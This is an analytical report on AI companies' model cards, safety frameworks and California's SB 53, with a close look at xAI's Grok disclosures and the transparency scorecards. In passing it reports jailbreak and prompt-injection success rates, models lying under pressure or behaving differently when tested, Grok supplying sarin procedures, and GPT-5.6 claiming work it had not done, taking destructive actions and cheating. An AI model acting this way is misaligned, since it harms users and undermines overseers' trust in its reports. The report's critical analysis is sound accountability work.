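Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that the model beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow at the production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a 17-page version with specific test results on 28 April.

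OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without publishing a safety report. It argued that the model was "not a frontier model" because its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. But a less capable model can still be easier to misuse. SplxAI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse, according to CyberScoop. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* later reported mixed scores for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people but only 0.23 on an academic test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o mini.

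Google made its exception by deciding what counted as a full release, and OpenAI made its own by deciding what counted as a frontier model.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in a letter of "a troubling breach of trust" over Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Joseph Miller, UK director of PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London, although other companies also appeared to have broken their promises.

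The parliamentarians based their complaint on Google's own promises, not on what a rival did. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google could reasonably defend its timing, since its promise to report publicly had no deadline. Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its pledge to assess risks before deployment.

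Google's record on outside testing was harder to defend. It had promised in Seoul to explain whether and how governments were involved in its assessments, yet in April it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the Institute. In August it told TIME that the Institute had received the model, but only after the public release, and named three other testers. The letter, or the reporting around it, got Google to answer, but Google accepted none of the three demands in its statement.

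### Rival researchers on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. An earlier version of Grok had just praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that it had published neither a system card nor any information about dangerous-capability tests. According to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as companies that customarily publish such documents. Barak added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, whereas even DeepSeek's easily fooled R1 model "at least sometimes requires jailbreak".

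Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing documentation "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, but said that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented their findings, and that xAI did not.

Publishing a safety report was a fairly low bar, since xAI could answer the complaint that it had published none by publishing a poor one. Barak's list included Meta, although Nolan pointed out that its Llama 4 model card was about as brief as the one critics had attacked Google for.

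Marks had also made the stronger claim that xAI did not test. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, called it "false" to suggest that the company had run no dangerous-capability tests, but gave no results (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). His correction was fair if true, but nobody outside xAI could check it without a safety report.

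Barak and Marks had an obvious conflict of interest because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with xAI for customers and researchers. OpenAI had also skipped a safety report for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. Barak said he was reluctant to post while working for a competitor, but added that "it's not about competition".

That assurance is worth little on its own, since a researcher with a commercial motive could give it too. But all four companies Barak named compete with OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the post was an advertisement. More importantly, anyone could check the main complaint by looking for a card on xAI's website. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI and works for none of these laboratories, noted the same absence. Staff at rival companies also have useful knowledge of which tests are routine. The conflict of interest may do more to distort which safeguards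 they ask for. An OpenAI researcher has little reason to demand something that OpenAI doesn't do, which may partly explain why the standard was so low.

### The documents of 20 August

xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would appear. On 20 August, about six weeks after the launch, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework, its first finished safety framework, and with it a model card for Grok 4. It cannot have publicised the card very widely, because TIME was still reporting nine days later that Grok 4 had no safety report.

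The criticism may have made xAI act sooner, but in a draft framework dated February, xAI (2025) had already promised an updated version within three months. European regulation may also have contributed, since xAI specified that the card covered versions of Grok 4 available to customers in the EU.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the model scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI called Grok 4's biology skills the area of highest concern and described filters that it had added to block questions about biological and chemical weapons. People had been using the model for about six weeks by then without this information.

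The February draft had included example limits for such scores. xAI removed most of them from the final framework.

| Test | Subject | Example limit, February | Grok 4's score | Limit, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virus experiments | 15% | 60% | None |
| BioLP-bench | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 47% | None |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology | 65% | 87% | None |
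| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 79% | None |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 30% | 43% | None |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50% | 43% | 50% |

Of the limits that can be compared with Grok 4's results, xAI kept only the one the model met. Although this looks bad, there is a respectable argument for it. A model that knows a lot of biology may still be safe to release if its safeguards stop it from sharing the dangerous parts, and xAI added a limit that requires Grok to answer fewer than one in twenty questions from a restricted set on biology and chemistry. The old limits were also only examples, and xAI had not said whether they applied to a model with its safeguards switched off, which is how it measured Grok 4.

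Other changes are harder to defend. In its February draft, xAI promised that internal and outside teams would attack Grok's safeguards to look for weaknesses, but it dropped the promise from the final version in August. The draft also treated safeguards as adequate "only if" Grok's scores stayed within the limits, while in the final version xAI said it would "balance various factors" when deciding whether to release a model.

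### Stein-Perlman's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices. In a post on the site, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk. xAI had not replied when the post appeared, so the best defences have to come from the company's own documents.

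Stein-Perlman objected most strongly to how xAI measured the risk of losing control of a model. Its only numerical limit for this was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. MASK first puts a model under pressure to lie and then asks neutrally what it believes. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes in that role and no when somebody asks it plainly, the answer counts as a lie. (Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, is one of MASK's authors.)

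A model that invents mammoths is doing what it seems to have been instructed to do. Stein-Perlman argued that this has almost nothing to do with the main danger, a model that pursues its own goals and hides them. Such a model could behave well during any test it recognised. xAI partly agreed, writing in the framework that a model may act differently if it can tell it is being tested. It still held that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more likely. That seems a fair reason to measure honesty, but a poor reason to make it the only limit.

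The limit was also very loose, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14% and avoided the rest. A model could pass by lying on 49%, answering honestly on 14% and avoiding the rest. xAI said it planned to add more limits. In December xAI (2025) published a successor framework with the same two limits and the same plan.

Stein-Perlman preferred the approaches of two rivals. Google DeepMind planned to use "control", which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it had bad goals, and Anthropic seemed to rely mainly on audits for such goals. Stein-Perlman accepted that the models of 2025 were too weak for misaligned goals to do much harm, but worried that xAI had shown little sign of preparing for stronger ones.

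xAI claimed that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor", such as a criminal group, from stealing critical information about its models. In February it had only intended to reach that standard. Stein-Perlman found the claim implausible, since xAI offered no evidence and even Google does not claim to be that secure. On the day of the claim, news broke that xAI had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later Musk alleged that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. These incidents don't disprove the claim, because neither the conversations nor the code are the model itself. But the alleged theft is still relevant, since a criminal group could bribe or threaten an insider. An outside auditor could have confirmed xAI's security without revealing its details. In December xAI listed some of its measures, including encryption and access controls,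 but it still named no auditor.

Stein-Perlman considered misuse a smaller problem but doubted xAI's results there too. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. Yet about a week after the card came out, Stein-Perlman found that Grok complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have tested requests that showed a clear intent to do harm, which a Plain question about sarin does not show. Grok was refusing the question by the time of the post, so xAI had probably kept working on the safeguards.

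xAI later discovered another problem with the same figures. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, it admitted that its earlier cards had reported results for English prompts only, although it had described a test in six languages. Across all the languages, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5% and 7% of harmful requests.

The same card included figures for a new filter that screens questions about restricted science. The filter missed 3% of the biology questions, but 20% when the tester added text designed to trick it. Whether it meets the 5% limit depends on whether such attacks count, which xAI had not specified in the framework, as Stein-Perlman had pointed out. The model may also refuse some of the questions the filter misses.

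Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI had edited the Grok 4 card within two days without changing its date. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. The Institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI deleted this and kept only a reassuring sentence that "third-party testing" showed Grok to be worse at hacking than a human professional. Stein-Perlman did not know why, and the reason may be innocent, such as a disagreement over what xAI could publish. But readers of the final card could not tell who had done the testing, and the parliamentarians were making the same complaint about Google that month.

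### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI published its second card, for a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1, on 26 August. The framework was six days old and set the limit for lying on MASK at 50%. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 71.9% of the questions.

AI Lab Watch pointed this out, and The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, a law that requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. Stein-Perlman told the outlet that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". That is only half right. xAI published the figure and acknowledged that it was higher than Grok 4's, but did not mention that it exceeded the company's own limit.

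xAI argued in the card that the result was no serious concern, since it expected people to use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. It also described the model as weaker than Grok 4 in every dangerous skill it had measured. The framework has no exemption for programming models in its limit on lying. It does, however, have a clause under which the benefits of a particular type of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI could have invoked that clause and explained its reasoning, but it did not. It missed its own criterion for release, then, although a lawyer could argue that the framework as a whole allowed the exception. A framework with such a broad exception does little to stop a release.

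The model did poorly on a risk that matters to programmers, which weakens the argument about programming. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, so an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in material it reads. In xAI's test, these attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time against Grok Code Fast 1, compared with 2% against Grok 4. xAI had set no limit for hijacking.

| Model | Date of card, 2025 | Lies on MASK |
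|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November | 46% |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the version that answers without reasoning first was over the limit, as the programming model had been. xAI had found that a short instruction to be truthful reduced lying from 63% to 54% in that version, and from 47% to 21% in the version that reasons. It left the instruction out of the product and recommended that developers add it themselves. Both versions of Grok 4.1 were under the limit, one of them by a single percentage point.

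### How much of the safeguard xAI copied

xAI adopted the visible part of the safeguard, and adopted it quickly. Its cards have the same kinds of content as its rivals' cards, and some of the same tests, including one for flattery from Anthropic and one for manipulation from OpenAI. After Grok 4, its cards also came out at about the same time as the models, which is better than Google managed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is more than superficial compliance, because publication was most of what Barak and Marks had asked for. It also made further criticism possible. Stein-Perlman could show that xAI had missed its own limit only because xAI had published both numbers.

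The link between test results and decisions is much weaker in xAI's documents than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and ruled that neither model had reached the "High" level in any of three categories of dangerous capability. Such a ruling can be wrong, but readers know who made it and against what standard. In the Grok 4 card, xAI said only that it believed the model presented a low risk. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI also did not copy its rivals' plans for detecting and responding to misuse. These parts of a safety program require more resources than a seven-page document, and neither Barak nor Marks had singled them out.

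xAI has kept publishing safety documents. METR still listed it among the companies with a published safety policy in December 2025, and xAI has since issued cards for several more models, including Grok 4.5. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK to measure honesty, which makes the newer results harder to compare with the old limit. In August 2026, xAI corrected the MASK result and several others in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's original date, this time with a public list of changes.

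## Model cards after California made them a legal duty, 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a transparency report with each new frontier model. In 2025, state law did not require xAI to publish a model card for Grok 4 or to stay within the limit it had set on lying by its models.

### Who must publish, and what

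The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models passed the computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, although US government tests suggested that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

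Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All of this can go in a model card or system card.

SB 53 treats a risk as "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because the model helped someone make a biological weapon. A card can therefore satisfy the law without mentioning children, elections or sexualised images.

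SB 53 narrows both exceptions that companies made for themselves in 2025. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably no longer exempt it, because the law treats a model as deployed once the company lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by how it compares with the company's other models, so GPT-4.1 would be exempt only if OpenAI had trained it below the threshold.

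The law requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and security, but the developer still chooses its own limits. The law encourages but does not require disclosures that match industry best practice. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. That is an improvement on 2025, when xAI could soften its framework without explaining why.

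The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents, makes misleading statements about its safety practices, or breaks its own framework. A developer that commits to less in its framework therefore has fewer ways to break it.

### Did lawmakers copy the leading companies?

In SB 53, California's legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. It did not name those that fell short. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that developers usually disclose such information in model cards. It adds that the cards vary so much in depth that some models can falsely appear safer than others.

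In a letter of support that the analysis reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that without a law, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, since it was already paying for long system cards and its rivals could save money by writing short ones.

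SB 53 drew on industry practice and on the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Both bills included independent audits at some stage. Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 to address opposition, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The remaining requirements were mostly things the leading developers already did. Their example made the law easier to defend, but it was less useful in arguing for audits, which were not yet normal practice.

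*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 can only partly explain New York's law, because the legislature there had passed its RAISE Act while SB 53 was still pending. The version it passed gave developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

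### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. At that level the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

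Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

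OpenAI's reading is reasonable as safety policy, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to do damage on its own. It is less convincing as an account of what the company had promised. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

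SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but none for breaking its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons.

The critics could hold OpenAI to its own text, so they did not need a rival's example in this case. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company only has to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and be honest about it.

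### Six days without a card

xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The news site Forkast reported that the model came with no model card and no safety benchmarks, and contrasted this with the system card OpenAI had published for its competing model, GPT-5.6. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish a transparency report alongside the model.

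The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. The company was late unless it had published the required information elsewhere on its website by 8 July. SpaceXAI could not easily argue that the law did not apply, because estimates had put an earlier xAI model above the computing threshold and the revenue test includes SpaceX. Although the company planned to add Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps later, it had already deployed the model to developers through its API and the programming tool Cursor.

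The six-day delay was much shorter than Grok 4's, which was about six weeks. But xAI had published its later 2025 cards more or less on time, before California required it, so the legal deadline did not make the company more punctual, at least in this case.

### What the Grok 4.5 card contains

SpaceXAI states that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The results begin with coding, office work and research, and the discussion of safety starts on page 14 of 22. The card includes much of the information that SB 53 requires, but not all of it.

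| SB 53 requires | Grok 4.5 card |
|---|---|
| Release date | Missing |
| Supported languages | No list, though SpaceXAI tested refusals in six languages |
| Intended uses | Mainly coding, engineering and professional work |
| Restrictions on use | A link to the acceptable use policy |
| Risk assessments under the safety framework | Tests on hacking, biology and chemistry, with no mention of a framework |
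| Role of outside evaluators | Nothing on outside safety evaluators |

SpaceXAI may have published the missing items elsewhere. The framework is the most important omission, because without it readers cannot tell what the test results mean for the decision to release the model. The card describes Grok 4.5's knowledge of hazardous biology as "sub-threshold" but does not give the threshold. The model scored 65.5% on the test of troubleshooting virus experiments, slightly higher than Grok 4 and far above the 15% limit that xAI had suggested and then dropped.

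SpaceXAI could have made a better case for itself. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. If these questions are comparable with those in the company's December 2025 framework, the model met the framework's limit of answering fewer than one in twenty. It also lied on only 0.67% of the questions in a revised version of MASK, which removes the weakness behind the woolly mammoth example by no longer counting obvious role-play as lying. The framework had set a limit of 50% for lying, but SpaceXAI now calls the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

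SpaceXAI also says in the card, "We do not restrict use of our model in any legitimate use case", and promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". The promise looks like a dig at Anthropic, whose Fable 5 appears in later charts with the label "with fallback". SpaceXAI calls its own safeguards "non-intrusive".

Elsewhere it presents those safeguards as stronger than its rivals'. A chart of results from HackerBench, its internal hacking test, appears to show Grok 4.5 complying with 7.8% of harmful requests, compared with 25.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Another internal test checked whether a programming agent had done the work it reported. Grok scored 84%, GPT-5.5 65% and Opus 4.8 59%. These results may be accurate, but SpaceXAI designed and ran the tests, so readers cannot check whether the tests favour Grok.

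According to Forkast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 documents cases in which the model claimed work it had not done, took destructive actions or went beyond what the user wanted. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 gives a comparative score for false claims but no such cases. The UK AI Security Institute found ways round all of GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards "within hours", which OpenAI says it fixed before the public release. The evaluator METR said the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. SpaceXAI reports that only 0.73% of jailbreak attempts on Grok 4.5 succeeded, but a low failure rate on a company's own collection of attacks is weak evidence of how a model would fare against experts who invent new ones.

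### The revision of 20 July

SpaceXAI issued a second version six days later. It was 28 pages long, up from 22, mostly because the company added tests of programming, circuit design and 3D modelling, and comparisons with GPT-5.6. The safety section stayed at about eight pages, with the same results for Grok, and still did not mention the framework or an outside safety evaluator.

SpaceXAI corrected an unfair comparison on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In the first version, Grok scored 80.4% with its safeguards off, while Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it had refused every task. The refusals showed that a safeguard worked but didn't measure the model's ability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures allowed SpaceXAI to correct this in the second version, which took rivals' scores from their own system cards, using results without safeguards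 where possible. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%. With two newer rivals added, Grok fell from first of three to third of six.

The label on the HackerBench results also changed, from "harmful compliance" in the first version to "harmful/dual-use compliance" in the second, while the numbers stayed the same. Some of the requests therefore serve defenders as well as attackers, and a developer might reasonably choose to answer them. This makes the rivals' higher figures less damning than they first looked.

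SpaceXAI also changed its description of how it ran two multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry, from safeguards on in the first version to safeguards off in the second, but reported identical scores. In the second version, the results for a test of web research, 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok, exactly match those for an unrelated test of database predictions, probably because someone copied them into the wrong chart. The web research results in the first version were 84.8% and 85.3%. SpaceXAI printed the revision date but no list of changes, so readers have to compare the two documents line by line to find them.

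### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI released its next model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that it was the second release in a row without a model card. That may have been true on launch day, but SpaceXAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card in August, five days after the card's original date. The card was therefore dated 26 August at the latest, so if it was late, it was probably by two weeks or less.

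SpaceXAI might also argue that it owed no new report. SB 53 requires one for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, describes Grok 4.6 as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". The argument would be awkward, though, because Grok 4.6 is a flagship model that SpaceXAI claimed could outperform Anthropic's Fable 5 in some areas, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

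### Who checks

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both allegations fit that expectation, since they came from a small watchdog group that read the companies' documents.

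After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to MEXC's *California builds AI oversight unit, presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His order to xAI about sexualised images that January had relied on other laws.

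The fine under SB 53 is unlikely to deter these companies. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, so a company that published a card six days late would probably pay far less than $1 million. The law may do more for cross-company comparison by giving critics a deadline and a list of required contents to check each card against.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI has also challenged a different disclosure law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement began. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and that xAI took the matter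 to a federal appeals court.

xAI's main argument is that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. US courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". xAI wants to limit that rule to advertising or offers of sale. It also contends that worries about biased AI partly motivated AB 2013, which would make the disclosures politically controversial. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law does not ask anyone to report on bias.

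Much depends on how strictly the appeals court tests the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The trial court chose an intermediate test, while California wants the most lenient one. A broad win for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 might be easier to challenge than the law now before the court, because a company's assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to dispute than the size of a dataset. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to lean towards California. xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act in April 2026 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

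xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by exposing trade secrets, but its rivals' conduct weakens that claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted their summaries by January 2026. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts these fairly general documents, xAI will probably have to show why a similar one would harm it when theirs did not harm them. The argument is weaker against SB 53 because that law lets developers redact trade secrets.

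SpaceXAI has since weakened its own argument. Its European summary for Grok 4.6 discloses that the training data contained more than 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and included posts from X, licensed material, conversations with users and text generated by Grok 4.3. California's AB 2013 requires much the same information. The summary does not affect the free-speech claim, since a company can publish something in Europe and still object when California orders it to disclose the same thing.

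## Two scorecards followed over several editions

Most of the critics discussed so far made their comparison only once or twice, but two scorecards have run longer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has come out three times since October 2023. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has come out four times since November 2024. Together they are the closest thing to a long-run test of cross-company comparison in AI. But both publishers have changed which companies they assess and which indicators they use, so a company's score can change even if the company does nothing.

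### How a company earns a point

The Transparency Index measures how much a company tells the public about its flagship model, not whether the model is safe. It has 100 indicators, each scored one or zero. In the first two editions, 32 covered what goes into a model (data, human labour, computing power), 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator separately, settle disagreements by discussion, and send the company a draft that it can contest. For the 2025 edition, the two scorers agreed on 89% of the points before any discussion (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

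Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* shows how exact an answer has to be. One indicator is the amount of computing power the company used to train its model. xAI had announced that it trained Grok 3 with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", but it got no point because that is not an amount. Its website also mentioned 200,000 chips in its data centre, but not whether Grok 3 had used all of them, so xAI got no point for hardware either. Its only point on the first 26 indicators was for disclosing that it provided the computers itself.

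Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, even if those practices are bad. A company that paid its data workers badly and published the figure would earn a point that a company with generous but undisclosed pay would miss.

### From 37 to 58

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published and scored them on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports. Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted did so, and the average rose to 58.

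Most of that increase came from information that companies disclosed when asked. On average, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44, seven points above 2023, and the different mix of companies might explain some of that difference.

All eight companies that appeared in both editions raised their scores, OpenAI by one point and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 50. AI21 published its first model card for Jurassic-2. AI21 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, also disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. This is unusually direct evidence that a scorecard changed what companies disclose, because they released the information while being scored.

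It is less clear that a poor score in 2023 was the reason. Bommasani and colleagues compared returning companies with newcomers, as the follow-up to the Gender Shades audit had done, but found almost no gap. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight returning companies. Four of the newcomers had released their model's weights, which tends to go with higher scores, so the real difference may be somewhat larger. Still, the request for a report seems to have mattered more than the earlier publicity. (The publicity may have helped persuade companies to answer the request, although some of them told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.)

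Some points were easy to earn. Scores on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies could say that they used no outside workers. Twelve of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated them for unintended harm and four for deliberate misuse. The researchers usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point. They also let each company choose its own flagship model, so a company could pick its best-documented one instead of its most important.

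### From 58 to 41

The average fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall was a real deterioration in transparency, which is how Wan and colleagues describe it, but the companies, the indicators and the way of collecting information had also changed since 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
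| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Most of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions dropped six points, from about 55 to about 49, while the overall average dropped seventeen. The five companies that left had averaged about 63 in 2024. The four that replaced them (xAI, Midjourney, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek) averaged less than 22.

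The indicators also got harder. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from old ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model. A company that repeated its old answer could therefore lose the point without becoming less open. Harder indicators make sense if the aim is to push companies to improve, but they make the average score much less useful as a record of whether companies did improve.

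Finally, the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers used public sources to compile reports on six other companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own in 2024. The compiled reports scored about half as much as those written by companies. One reason is that a company can disclose facts that outsiders can't find. Companies could also respond to their draft scores, and they gained almost 10 points on average by clarifying or adding to their answers. AI21 gained 19.

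However, companies that declined do seem more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of six on these, and the others scored 3.5.

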